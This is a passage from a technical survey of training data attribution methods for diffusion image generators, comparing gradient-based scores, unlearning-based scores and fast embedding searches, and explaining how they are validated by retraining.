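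A more basic problem is that the loss measures how well the model removes noise from a picture, but an investigator wants to know whether the model would still have produced that picture. The probability of generating it is the natural quantity to study, but it is hard to compute for a diffusion model and harder to differentiate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried several substitutes, including the ordinary loss and a standard lower bound on the log-probability. To their surprise, gradients of the ordinary loss predicted changes in the lower bound better than the lower bound's own gradients did.

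Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared the predictions with the actual losses of models retrained on random halves of the data. Removing data nearly always raised the loss on a generated picture, but the formula predicted rises and falls about equally often and tended to overestimate their size. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that training on a work raised the loss on the output. The researchers consider the scores useful for exploring a model and choosing data, but not accurate enough for copyright cases that depend on the predicted amounts. An investigator can use the scores to rank works, but not to measure each work's share of an output.

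Zheng and colleagues found that a loss with no theoretical justification gave better rankings. Their method, D-TRAK, replaces the squared error of the predicted noise with the squared size of the prediction, as if the true noise were always zero. With N now standing for the network's prediction and ε for the true noise, the gradients are:

ordinary loss: average of 2(N − ε)ᵀ∇N

D-TRAK: average of 2Nᵀ∇N

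On CIFAR-2, D-TRAK had an LDS of 25.7% with 100 timesteps, compared with TRAK's 15.9%. With 10 timesteps, it still reached 18.8%. Even the plain average of the numbers in the prediction worked better than the ordinary loss. When Zheng and colleagues blended the ordinary loss and the squared size in different proportions, the blend equivalent to the ordinary loss had the lowest LDS. They suggest that D-TRAK preserves more of the information in ∇N, but say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

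Part of TRAK's weakness may come from its treatment of curvature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used K-FAC with the ordinary loss and obtained a higher LDS than D-TRAK did in all their tests. They also object that Zheng and colleagues used LDS both to choose D-TRAK's loss and then to judge it.

### Comparing predictions with and without a work

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for D-TRAK's success in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. A change in loss depends on how far each model's prediction is from the true noise, but attribution should measure how far the original and retrained models' predictions are from each other. Suppose one number in the true noise is 1.0, the original model predicts 0.8 and the retrained model predicts 1.2. Both squared errors are 0.04, so the loss is unchanged even though the prediction has changed by 0.4.

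D-TRAK's loss avoids this problem by leaving out the true noise. However, it reduces the whole prediction to a single number and so misses changes that leave its size the same. If a two-number prediction goes from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.3), its squared size is 0.25 both times. The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) measures the difference directly:

average of ‖prediction of the original model − prediction of the model without work j‖²

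Lin and colleagues avoid retraining by using two approximations. They treat the prediction as linear in the parameters, and they estimate the change in the parameters with one step of Newton's method. The result again contains an inverse curvature matrix multiplied by a gradient for work j, but this is the gradient of the prediction instead of the loss. Like TRAK, DAS uses random projections to keep the matrix small.

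Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, start from the direction in which the model pushes a noisy picture at each step, which diffusion researchers call the score. Their method, TID, estimates how much that direction would change near the output if one work were missing. This definition also covers flow matching and other versions of diffusion. Let g(x) be the gradient of the sum of all the numbers in the network's prediction for a noisy version of x, and G the corresponding curvature matrix, approximated with K-FAC. The TID score is then

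average over noise draws of [g(y)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(xⱼ)]²

Each draw adds the same noise to the output and to the training work. TID also rescales the gradients to a common length in each layer, so that works with large gradients don't dominate. Because of the square, a TID score is never negative. It estimates how much a work mattered, but not whether the work made the output more or less likely.

To test the rankings, Liu and colleagues generated 20 pictures. For each picture, they removed the top-ranked 2% of training works, retrained the model and generated the picture again from the same noise. They repeated this with six seeds on three collections: CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 paintings and MS-COCO captioned photographs. In the table, 0.5 means the pictures changed no more than after removing random works, and 1 means the two cases were always distinguishable. The CLIP row is for rankings based only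 on similarity between embeddings.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | Network passes needed for a new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | One pass of a separate image encoder |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 | Gradients for the output only |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | Gradients for the output only |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | Gradients for the output and for every training work |
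| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 | Forward passes for the output only |

A method based on unlearning did slightly better than TID on CIFAR-10, with 0.870, and worse on the other two collections.

Liu and colleagues then changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10. Differentiating the ordinary loss instead of TID's own quantity lowered the result from 0.835 to 0.757. Differentiating D-TRAK's squared size gave 0.814, so the advantage over the ordinary loss that Zheng and colleagues found also holds with K-FAC and a different test. Adding different noise to the output and the training work was almost as harmful as using the ordinary loss. Two correction terms that the exact derivation requires made practically no difference.

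The best approximation of the curvature remains uncertain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got slightly better results when they computed it from targets sampled from the model's own predictions. In TID, however, sampling the targets lowered the result to 0.792. The two teams took gradients of different quantities and used different tests, so their results don't show which approximation is closer to the true curvature.

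### From hours to milliseconds

TID is too slow for a service that has to trace every image it produces. With 32 noise levels and 50,000 training images, it needs 1.6 million forward and backward passes, though several outputs can share them. Storing the training gradients instead would take about a petabyte.

TIDE, the last method in the table, replaces these calculations with a small network that learns to reproduce TID's rankings. As the diffusion model processes a noisy picture, the small network converts the model's internal activity into an embedding of 768 numbers. Each training step computes the TID scores between 128 training works and adjusts the network so that the cosine similarities between their embeddings rank the works in the same order. Mistakes near the top of the ranking count most. The developer then computes and stores the embeddings of all training works once, so tracing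 an output requires only computing its embedding and finding the nearest stored ones.

This takes milliseconds, less time than generating the picture, and needs 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation per output than TID. Preparation for CIFAR-10 took 3.8 hours on one processor and produced a 0.15-gigabyte file. DAS, which is also fast once prepared, needed 18.1 hours of preparation and 3.3 gigabytes of storage. On generated pictures, TIDE's rankings correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89.

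TIDE works only for the model and training set it was trained on, so a developer must retrain it for each new model. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on models with about 100 million parameters and at most 118,287 training images, none larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Those results don't show how well the rankings would work for a commercial generator.

### Concepts, patches and changes to the picture

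The influence formula works for any quantity that has a gradient, so an investigator can replace the loss on the whole picture with a measure of one aspect of it. Concept-TRAK does this to estimate which training works the model learned a single concept from, such as a style or a type of object. An illustrator whose style appears in a generated picture of a car cares more about which works the model learned that style from than about which photographs of cars influenced the picture.

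Zhao and colleagues use their patch comparison to locate influence within a picture. They add noise to the generated picture and compare the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set. They score each training image by adding up its 100 best matches over all positions and averaging over five noise levels. The best patch size grew with the noise level, from a few pixels across to about 20. Since every score is a sum over patches, the program can highlight the parts of a training image that contribute to its score.

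Zhao and colleagues report an LDS of 15.9% for patch comparison on CIFAR-2, close to the 18.8% they list for D-TRAK with 10 timesteps. With 100 timesteps, Zheng and colleagues measured 25.7% for D-TRAK on CIFAR-2 and 16.1% on CIFAR-10, where patch comparison reached 7.4%. Patch comparison still scores far higher than CLIP similarity, which had an LDS of 4.0% on CIFAR-2 and 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

The sensitivity analysis by Scarvelis and Solomon predicts how the picture itself would change. It avoids the parameters altogether by starting from the formula for an ideal denoiser. Differentiating that formula shows what happens when some chosen works gain a little weight in the training set. For each unit of added weight,

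change in the estimate = r × (estimate from the chosen works alone − the model's estimate)

where r is the probability density of the noisy picture under the chosen works divided by its density under the whole training set. Works that could hardly have produced the noisy picture have an r near zero and no effect.

In the earlier example with two one-number images, −1 and +1, a noisy value of 0.2 at noise level 1 gave an estimate of 0.20. For the image +1, r is about 1.2, so the rate of change is 1.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.96. Moving 1% of the training weight to +1 raises the estimate by about 0.01. Extrapolating to the complete removal of +1 gives 0.20 − 0.96 = −0.76, but the true answer is −1, because that is the only image left. As with the influence function, the prediction is reliable only for small changes.

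The program predicts how the finished picture would change by following these shifts through all the denoising steps, including each shift's effect on later steps. Scarvelis and Solomon report that the predictions correlate with the changes they observed after retraining and fine-tuning. However, their method uses the trained network's estimate in place of an ideal denoiser's, and the network may not respond to a change in its training data as an ideal denoiser would.

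### Signs of an unreliable ranking

Two training runs on the same works can produce models that behave differently, because the seed determines the starting parameters and the order in which the works appear. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained three models on every subset and averaged them when they measured LDS. A ranking from a single model can still depend on the seed. A developer can test for this by training a second model with another seed and scoring the works for the same output with both models. If a work ranks first with only one of them, its position may be due to chance.

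Rankings can also change with technical settings. TRAK gave its best results on CIFAR-2 with parameters saved before the end of training, but an investigator often has only the final ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK performed much worse with 16-bit numbers, its software's default, than with 32-bit numbers. If a different damping factor or number format changes the top of the list, the ranking is not reliable enough to use as evidence.

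It is also a warning sign when the same works top the list for every output. Twenty unrelated lists, each containing 2% of the training set, would together cover about 33% of it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the CLIP similarity lists covered only 20.7% of ArtBench-10, compared with 28.5% for TID and 29.5% for TIDE. Some overlap is legitimate, since two portraits may well share sources. But a work with unusually large gradients can get a high score whatever the model generates. This part of the score is called global influence. When Liu and colleagues stopped rescaling the gradients, TID's result on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.783.

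A plausible list of training images doesn't show that the ranking is sound. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method Liu and colleagues tried ranked skateboarding scenes highest, including CLIP similarity, which scored lowest on MS-COCO in the removal test.

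## Scoring training works by making the model unlearn the output

Attribution by unlearning changes the model and measures the effect, whereas a gradient score predicts it from a formula. The developer trains a copy of the finished model until it gets worse at reproducing the generated picture, then measures how much the copy's loss, or error, has risen on each training work. The works whose loss rises most are the most likely sources.

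### Why the reversed test should work

The test takes one round of unlearning per output, followed by a loss measurement for each training work. Unlearning each training work in turn and checking the loss on the output may seem more natural, but it would take 118,287 rounds of unlearning for MS-COCO.

The influence function gives a reason to expect the same ranking from both. Suppose the parameters move by a small multiple γ of H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, y), which raises the loss on the output y. The loss on training work j then changes by about

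γ ∇ℓ(θ, xⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, y)

The influence function multiplies the same three factors in the opposite order. Because the curvature matrix H is symmetric, the order makes no difference, and with γ = 1/N the two scores are equal. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that its method reduces to the influence function. The result assumes that the model is near the lowest point of its training loss and that the step is small enough that each work's loss changes linearly.

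The earlier example with two parameters and two training works shows what happens when the step is too large. The output's gradient was (1, −2) and the curvature was 4 and 1, so unlearning moves the parameters by γ × (¼, −2). With γ = 0.01, the loss on A rises by 0.0102 and the loss on B falls by 0.0098, both close to the predicted 0.01. With γ = ½, the formula predicts a rise of ½ for A and a fall of ½ for B. Instead, the losses rise by 1.03 and 0.03, so B, which opposed the output, now seems to have supported it slightly. A still ranks first because both losses curve equally. In a real network the curvature differs between works, so a large step can change their ranking.

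Practical methods take larger steps than the theory allows, so they depend on experiments for support. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) note that a rise in a work's loss after the model unlearns the output does not prove that the work caused the output, but they cite experiments in which the two directions correlate.

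### The algorithm step by step

Wang and colleagues begin by raising the loss on the generated picture, using its original prompt. If training did only this, the model would quickly get worse at everything. They therefore look for parameters that minimise

−(loss on the output) + (sum of the losses on all training works)

Recomputing the second term at every step would be too slow. They replace it with a penalty on moving away from the original parameters θ₀:

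(N/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

F is the Fisher information matrix, a stand-in for the curvature built from gradients. The method keeps only its diagonal, which holds one number per parameter: the average squared gradient over the training data. Each unlearning step is then

θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, y)

where α sets the step size. A parameter whose average squared gradient is 100 times larger moves only a hundredth as far for the same gradient, which protects what the model has learned about other pictures.

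The unlearning step changes only the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture. The keys determine which parts of the picture match each word, and the values determine how those parts change. The program computes the loss on every training image before and after unlearning, then ranks the images by how much their loss increased. To save time, it samples only every 50th or 100th of the 1,000 timesteps.

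To test the method, called AbU, Wang and colleagues generated 110 pictures with a model trained on MS-COCO. For each one, they removed the 500 training images that AbU ranked highest, retrained the model and measured the rise in the loss on the picture. The average rise was 0.0056, compared with 0.0054 for D-TRAK and 0.0035 after removing random images. To get the same rise with random images, they would have had to remove about 57,500, nearly half the collection. D-TRAK did better on another measure, how much the pixels changed when the retrained model generated the picture again from the same noise.

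Without the protection term, removing the top-ranked images had no more effect than removing random ones. Restricting which layers the unlearning step changed mattered less. When the step changed all the weights, removing the top 4,000 images raised the loss by 0.0084 instead of 0.0098. D-TRAK's altered loss helps gradient methods but made the unlearning results worse.

The same procedure can trace part of a picture. Wang and colleagues took a generated scene with a motorcycle and a stop sign, and raised the loss only inside a box around one object at a time. The procedure traced the two objects to different training images.

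### Limiting the unlearning and fixing the noise

AbU takes a fixed number of steps, although some pictures are harder to unlearn than others. MUCS, the method of Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI, sets a limit instead. Let L₀ be the average loss of a network with random, untrained parameters. MUCS continues ordinary training on the training set while raising the loss on the output, by minimising

average loss on training works − 0.2 × average of min(loss on the output, L₀)

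Once the loss on a noisy version of the output exceeds L₀, raising it further brings no benefit. Training stops when the second average reaches 95% of L₀. By then, the model handles the output about as badly as an untrained network would. This took an average of 109 steps for MS-COCO. The real training data, rather than AbU's penalty, protects the model's other knowledge.

The second change concerns the comparison of losses. A diffusion model's loss on a work depends heavily on the noise added to it. Suppose the original model has losses of 0.10 and 0.30 on the same work under two noise draws, and unlearning raises them to 0.11 and 0.33. Comparing within each draw shows a rise of 10% both times. If the program instead compared the original model under the second draw with the unlearned model under the first, it would find a fall of 0.19. MUCS therefore uses the same 100 pairs of noise and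 noise level for both models and for every training work. For each pair it computes

(loss after − loss before) / (loss after + loss before)

and averages the results. In the example, both draws give about 0.048, so a draw with a high loss does not dominate the score. The noise levels are those of the generation process, without the last 30%, which mostly affects fine detail.

Serrà and colleagues used the same kind of removal test as Liu and colleagues, where chance is 0.5. The scores below are averages over four measures of image similarity. DINO similarity compares embeddings from a general-purpose image network.

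| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | Minutes per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 | Up to 0.2 |
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 36 to 88 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 36 to 101 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 41 to 114 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 23 to 57 |

MUCS has a large lead on CIFAR-10 but a small one on MS-COCO, where DINO similarity scored higher on one of the four measures, 0.766 against 0.715.

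Computing the losses with the same noise contributed most to the result. When Serrà and colleagues compared losses under different noise on MS-COCO, the scores fell by 19% on average. Subtracting the losses without dividing by their sum lowered the scores by 5.7%, and replacing the limit with a fixed 109 steps lowered them by 4.2%. Any method that compares diffusion losses could use the same noise without extra computation.

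AbU did hardly better than chance in these tests, although it had matched or beaten D-TRAK on most measures in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Each team was testing its own method. Serrà and colleagues tuned AbU's settings only on CIFAR-10, while they tuned D-TRAK and DAS on every collection. Their CIFAR-10 model also takes no prompt, so it has no text layers and AbU could not restrict its changes to them. Still, the results show that AbU can fail badly on another model.

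### Unlearning a whole group

An artist's whole archive can matter to an output even when no single work does, so adding up the scores of single works can give the wrong score for a group of works, such as those in one style.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, unlearn the group itself and then check how well the changed model explains the output. They measure this with the ELBO, the standard lower bound on the log-probability of a picture:

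score of a group = ELBO under the full model − ELBO under the model without the group

A high score means the picture is less probable without the group. This tests the group's influence directly, because the model unlearns the group rather than the output. The test is practical because there are far fewer groups than works, and the developer can reuse the unlearned models for every output.

For a model without prompts, GUDA takes a noisy version of an image from the group and trains the network to denoise it towards the ten nearest images outside the group. Each of the ten gets a weight that decreases exponentially with its squared distance, as in the formula for the ideal denoiser. A second loss term keeps the predictions for the remaining images close to the original model's.

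Prompts make this harder, because a model trained without a style would also have been trained without prompts describing it. GUDA therefore keeps the subject of the prompt and substitutes another style. For a picture in the style "Abstractionism", it might replace "dynamic forms, energetic" with "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". The unlearned model must then respond to the old prompt as the original model responds to the new one.

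Murata and colleagues checked the scores against models trained without each group. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, GUDA and retraining agreed on the most influential class for 72.7% of 2,048 generated pictures. Averaging DAS scores over each class gave 71.6%, so GUDA's advantage there is mainly speed. GUDA took about 2 hours for the whole set, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining. It was much less reliable at ranking the other classes, and its rank correlation with retraining across all ten was only 0.265.

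The second test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. The task was to identify which of 16 styles had most influenced each of 320 pictures. GUDA chose the same style as retraining for 45.6% of the pictures, CLIP similarity for 33.8% and AbU for 4.7%, which is below the 6.25% expected from guessing. The AbU figure comes from a version that the team adapted to groups and ran on only 20 images per style.

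"Retraining" here meant fine-tuning the same starting model again without one style. The original Stable Diffusion may already have learned from similar pictures on the web, and the test cannot detect that influence. GUDA also requires every work to belong to exactly one group, which is awkward for a picture that mixes two styles.

### Turning slow scores into a fast search

AbU and MUCS, like TID, are too slow for a service that traces every picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), who also developed AbU, addressed this in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* with an embedding like TIDE's. They first improved AbU by replacing the diagonal matrix with a refined version of K-FAC, the curvature approximation used for gradient scores, and called the result AbU+. Then they trained a small network to reproduce AbU+'s rankings.

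To collect examples, they generated 5,000 pictures with the MS-COCO model and used AbU+ to score the 10,000 training images most similar to each, which gave 50 million scores. The small network combines an image's DINO embedding and its caption's CLIP embedding into a new embedding. During training, one example in ten is a random image from outside the 10,000, labelled as the least influential, so that the network also learns to rank unrelated images last.

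The table gives the cost per output on the MS-COCO model and the rise in loss after removing the top 500 images and retraining.

| Method | Time per output | Stored data | Rise in loss (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | None | None | 3.51 |
| DINO and CLIP text, before training | 18.6 milliseconds | 578 MB | 4.88 |
| Trained embedding | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB | 5.28 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 5.18 |
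| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 |
| AbU | 2.3 hours | 0.4 GB | 5.57 |
| AbU+ | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 |

The trained embedding is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and more than 400,000 times faster than AbU+. It keeps about three quarters of AbU+'s advantage over random removal, compared with about 60% for the same embeddings before training. Collecting the scores took 1,250 hours of processor time, so the embedding saves time overall only after it has replaced AbU+ for roughly 550 outputs.

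The search ranks training images but doesn't measure how much each contributed, so it can't show whether one image dominated or thousands contributed equally. That is a serious gap for anyone dividing a payment. The search also reproduces AbU+'s errors. Wang and colleagues built a second embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4, using more than 15,000 processor hours to collect scores, but could not check it by retraining. Its top results often match the words of the prompt more than the generated picture. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, both AbU+ and the embedding returned pictures of owls, although the generated picture contained none. The team's tests can't show whether those owl pictures influenced how the model interprets the prompt or whether AbU+ is wrong at this scale.

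### Cost, access and settings compared with gradients

Gradient methods do most of their computation in advance and need a lot of storage. D-TRAK stores 30 GB for MS-COCO, more than the 19 GB of training images. AbU stores little but must remeasure the loss on every training image for each new output. The unlearning step took only about two minutes in tests by Wang and colleagues.

The two teams' timings seem to conflict. D-TRAK took 47 seconds on MS-COCO in one study and 101 minutes in the other, where MUCS was faster. The first figure assumes that the training gradients are already stored, while Serrà and colleagues report amortised times, which spread shared work over the outputs. Preparation time matters to an investigator with one disputed picture, but a service that traces every picture can mostly ignore it.

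Both approaches require the model's weights and the training set. An unlearning method can score the training works just by running the model forward on them, but it needs gradients beforehand. AbU averages gradients over about five passes through MS-COCO to estimate F, and MUCS trains on further batches of training works for each output. MUCS also needs the original training recipe, including the optimiser and noise schedule. Once a developer has built the fast embedding, a search needs only the output, its prompt and the stored list.

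Both approaches are sensitive to their settings. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Murata and colleagues, raising the damping factor of DAS from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered its agreement with retraining from 71.6% to 29.3%. GUDA's agreement fell from 72.7% to 52.0% when the weight on forgetting was a tenth of the chosen value. Unlearning has more settings, since the developer must choose the step size, the number of steps, the strength of the protection and the layers to change.

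### Signs that the unlearning has failed

A developer can easily check for damage to unrelated pictures by generating pictures from other prompts with the original and the unlearned model, using the same seeds, and comparing them. Wang and colleagues did this for 40 unlearned pictures, with 99 other prompts each. With AbU, the mean squared pixel difference was 0.093 for the unlearned picture and 0.022 for the others. Without the protection term, the figures were 0.081 and 0.033. Unlearning without that term also clearly changed the target picture, but its rankings were no better than chance. A model's failure to regenerate the output is therefore not evidence that the ranking is right.

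A ranking may also depend on when the unlearning stops. One step was enough for AbU on MS-COCO. On Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on a few known pictures, unlearning for 100 steps found those pictures much more often than unlearning for one. GUDA's agreement with retraining rose from 61.0% after 10 passes through the data to 72.7% after 20, then stayed nearly level up to 50. In a real dispute nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the investigator should save the model at several points and compare the rankings. If the top-ranked works change from one point to the next, the result depends on the stopping point.

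Lists for unrelated outputs should also differ. In the tests by Serrà and colleagues, each list held 2% of the training set, so two random lists would share about 2% of their entries. MUCS lists shared 3% to 4%, while AbU lists shared 26% to 40%. The AbU overlap suggests that many works ranked high because almost any unlearning would have raised their loss.

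## Checking influence scores against retrained models

An influence score is a prediction of how a model would differ if a certain work had been left out of its training data. The direct check is to retrain the model without that work and compare the two models. Researchers rarely do this for a single work, because chance differences between training runs usually hide its effect.

### The trouble with removing one work

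Two training runs on the same works produce different models if their random seeds differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed one example at a time from a standard dataset about concrete and retrained a small network with many seeds. The results varied widely between seeds, and their spread was much the same whichever example was missing, so the predicted and measured effects had a correlation close to 0. The researchers found a correlation only when they compared averages over many seeds.

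Suppose the loss on an output varies from one retraining to the next with a standard deviation of 10 units, even when the training data stays the same, and removing a certain work raises the loss by 1 unit on average. If a researcher trains n models with the work and n without it, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of 10 × √(2/n). To make the effect twice its standard error, the researcher would have to train 800 models of each kind.

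*LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of this type on GPT2-small, a small text model. The test covered 50 removed examples and 50 seeds, which required 2,550 training runs. For each seed, the runs with and without an example shared starting parameters and the order of examples, which cancels part of the noise.

Averaging also changes the question. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that attribution methods normally predict how a new model would behave on average, whereas a dispute usually concerns one particular model. It proposes holding all the randomness of training fixed, so that only changes to the data can change the result. To test a claim about one model this way, an investigator would need the original run's training set, seeds and data order.

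Removing more works increases the effect without increasing the noise much. Practical tests therefore change hundreds or thousands of works at once.

### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for random subsets of the training set. Researchers draw M subsets, usually with half the works in each, and train at least one model on every subset. They measure each model's loss on the output and add up the attribution scores of the works in its subset. Then they rank the subsets twice, by total score from the highest and by loss from the lowest. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of subset i, and there are no ties,

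LDS = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_M²) / (M(M² − 1))

The published figure is an average over many outputs. A value of 1 means the scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means the ranking is no better than guessing.

Take four works with scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, and four subsets of two works each:

| Subset | Total score | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank | d² |
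|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.031 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.034 | 3 | 1 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 0.033 | 2 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.038 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. With only four subsets, random scores would have a 1 in 24 chance of giving a perfect order.

Zhao and colleagues trained three models on each of 64 subsets, or 192 models per training set. This takes a lot of computing, but the same models can test any number of outputs and methods. The best method in their comparison, D-TRAK, had an LDS of 11.1% on pictures generated by the CIFAR-10 model and 16.8% on generated faces. A rank correlation of 0.111 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the subsets' ranks. For a single output, it could easily be chance, because with 64 subsets useless scores give correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation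 of about 0.13. D-TRAK had a higher LDS on real photographs that the CIFAR-10 model had not seen (14.7%) than on the pictures that model generated, so it matters which kind of image a figure refers to.

Retraining noise accounts for part of the shortfall. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship for ordinary correlation, which differed from rank correlation by at most about 0.02 in their tests:

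measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance between models trained on the same subset divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, λ was 3.43. At that noise level, perfect predictions would score 0.48 with one model per subset, 0.68 with three and 0.77 with five. If diffusion models were equally noisy, D-TRAK's 11% would correspond to a true value of about 16%, which is still low. LDS figures are not directly comparable between studies that use different values of R.

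Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-model LDS with between a fifth and half as many training runs. They also correct a bias that arises when there are few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a result as 96 did without it.

A deeper objection to the LDS is that it assumes influence is additive. Suppose a generated watercolour of a lighthouse depends on four groups of works. Groups 1 and 2 contain lighthouses, groups 3 and 4 contain watercolours, and the model needs at least one group of each kind. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a four-group function of this form. By symmetry, all four groups get the same score, so any two of them have the same total. Yet a model could make the picture if trained on groups 1 and 3 but not if trained on groups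 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues avoided the LDS in their 2024 study because unlearning scores and similarity scores are not meant to be added.

One extreme score can also spoil the result, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes. If work C in the example had a score of 100 instead of 1, the LDS would fall from 0.8 to −0.6. The test also usually predicts one number for the whole picture, so it is poorly suited to questions about a single aspect. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) rejects it for that reason when identifying which images support a particular factor in a picture.

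### Removing the top-ranked works

An investigator usually needs only the top of the ranking to be right. A leave-k-out test checks this by removing the k highest-ranked works, retraining the model from scratch and measuring how well the new model can still produce the output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang et al., 2025) calls this the "gold standard". The study used 110 outputs and removed 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images for each, training a separate model every time, which required 330 models per method.

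The test succeeds if the loss on the output rises more, or the regenerated picture changes more, than it does after removing the same number of random works. Pictures can be compared because separately trained diffusion models tend to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. Serrà and colleagues found that the pictures were very similar even after they removed 40% of the training images at random.

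The random control is essential because the loss rises even when the removed images are chosen at random. In the 2025 study, removing 500 random images raised the loss by 3.51 thousandths, and removing 4,000 raised it by 3.47. Removing eight times as many images made almost no difference, so the missing images can't be the main cause of the rise. Probably any newly trained model fits the picture less well than the model that generated it. Only the rise beyond the control counts as evidence of influence. That extra rise was 2.3 thousandths for the top 500 images chosen by AbU+, the improved unlearning method, and 7.2 thousandths for its top 4,000.

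Serrà and colleagues reduced the retraining needed by testing 20 pictures together. They retrained the model once, without the top 2% of works for each picture. They did this six times, so testing 120 pictures took only six retrained models per method and dataset, in addition to the six original models and the random controls. But each retraining leaves out up to 40% of the training set, so a picture may change because of works removed for another picture.

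Even with a separate model for each output, a successful test supports only the list as a whole. If removing 4,000 works changes the picture, perhaps only 500 of them mattered, so no creator on the list can conclude from the test that their own work made a difference. The test also does not check the order of the list, because swapping the first and last works would leave the retrained model the same.

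The result can depend on how researchers measure the change. Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked images for each of 60 pictures. Their patch comparison had a lower LDS than D-TRAK, but its removals changed the pixels more. On faces, the median distance was 14.4, compared with 13.2 for D-TRAK. D-TRAK's removals had a slightly larger effect when measured by CLIP similarity.

### Planting a known source

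Researchers can also create outputs with at least one known source. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a chosen image or a small set of images, then generated pictures of the new object or in the new style. The added images must have influenced those pictures, so a good attribution method should rank them above other training images.

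The team fine-tuned more than 18,000 models, which took about six minutes each, and made over 4 million pictures. 6,930 models learned an object from a single photograph, and 11,362 learned a style from about seven images on average. The prompts described the object in new scenes or in another medium, such as watercolour. Most of the models provided examples for training better embeddings, and the team reserved 2,098 for the final tests.

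For each test picture, the team mixed the planted images with a million random images from LAION and searched the whole collection for the images most similar to the picture. They measured the share of planted images that appeared in the top ten, which would be about one in 100,000 for a random search. The share ranged from 19% to 55% for objects and from 17% to 23% for styles, depending on the embedding network. General-purpose networks such as DINO and CLIP did better than the copy detector SSCD. These networks also did better than ALADIN, a network designed to describe style, even when the planted source was a style. Training a small extra layer on the planted examples improved the results, including for kinds of objects and an art collection that were not in its training data.

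Finding a planted source may be far easier than finding one work among the millions in an ordinary training set, because fine-tuning gives the planted image extra weight. To test how far the results carry over, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 1 to 1,000 unrelated MS-COCO images. An embedding's result on the main benchmark predicted its result well for sets of 10 and 100, but less well for 1,000. Images from the original training also influence the generated pictures, so the known answer is incomplete.

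The 2025 removal tests by Wang and colleagues are a stronger reason for caution because they included embeddings trained on planted sources. Removing the 500 images ranked highest by DINO raised the loss by 0.00476 with the original embeddings and by 0.00475 with the trained ones. For CLIP, the increase in loss went only from 0.00418 to 0.00435. Training on planted sources did little to help the embeddings identify images whose removal affects an ordinary output.

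### Current methods under the same test

The most recent comparisons for images use the shared removal test. Serrà and colleagues published theirs in May 2026, and Liu and colleagues published theirs in September 2026. Each cell gives the May result first and the September result second. As in the earlier tables, each result is an average over four measures of image similarity, and 0.5 is no better than random removal. The years show when each attribution method first became public.

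| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.654 / 0.590 | 0.716 / 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.630 / 0.631 | 0.576 / 0.567 | 0.720 / 0.731 |
| D-TRAK (2023) | 0.702 / 0.671 | 0.748 / 0.720 | 0.713 / 0.711 |
| Forward-INF (2024) | 0.539 / not tested | 0.642 / not tested | 0.624 / not tested |
| AbU (2024) | 0.548 / not tested | 0.510 / not tested | 0.531 / not tested |
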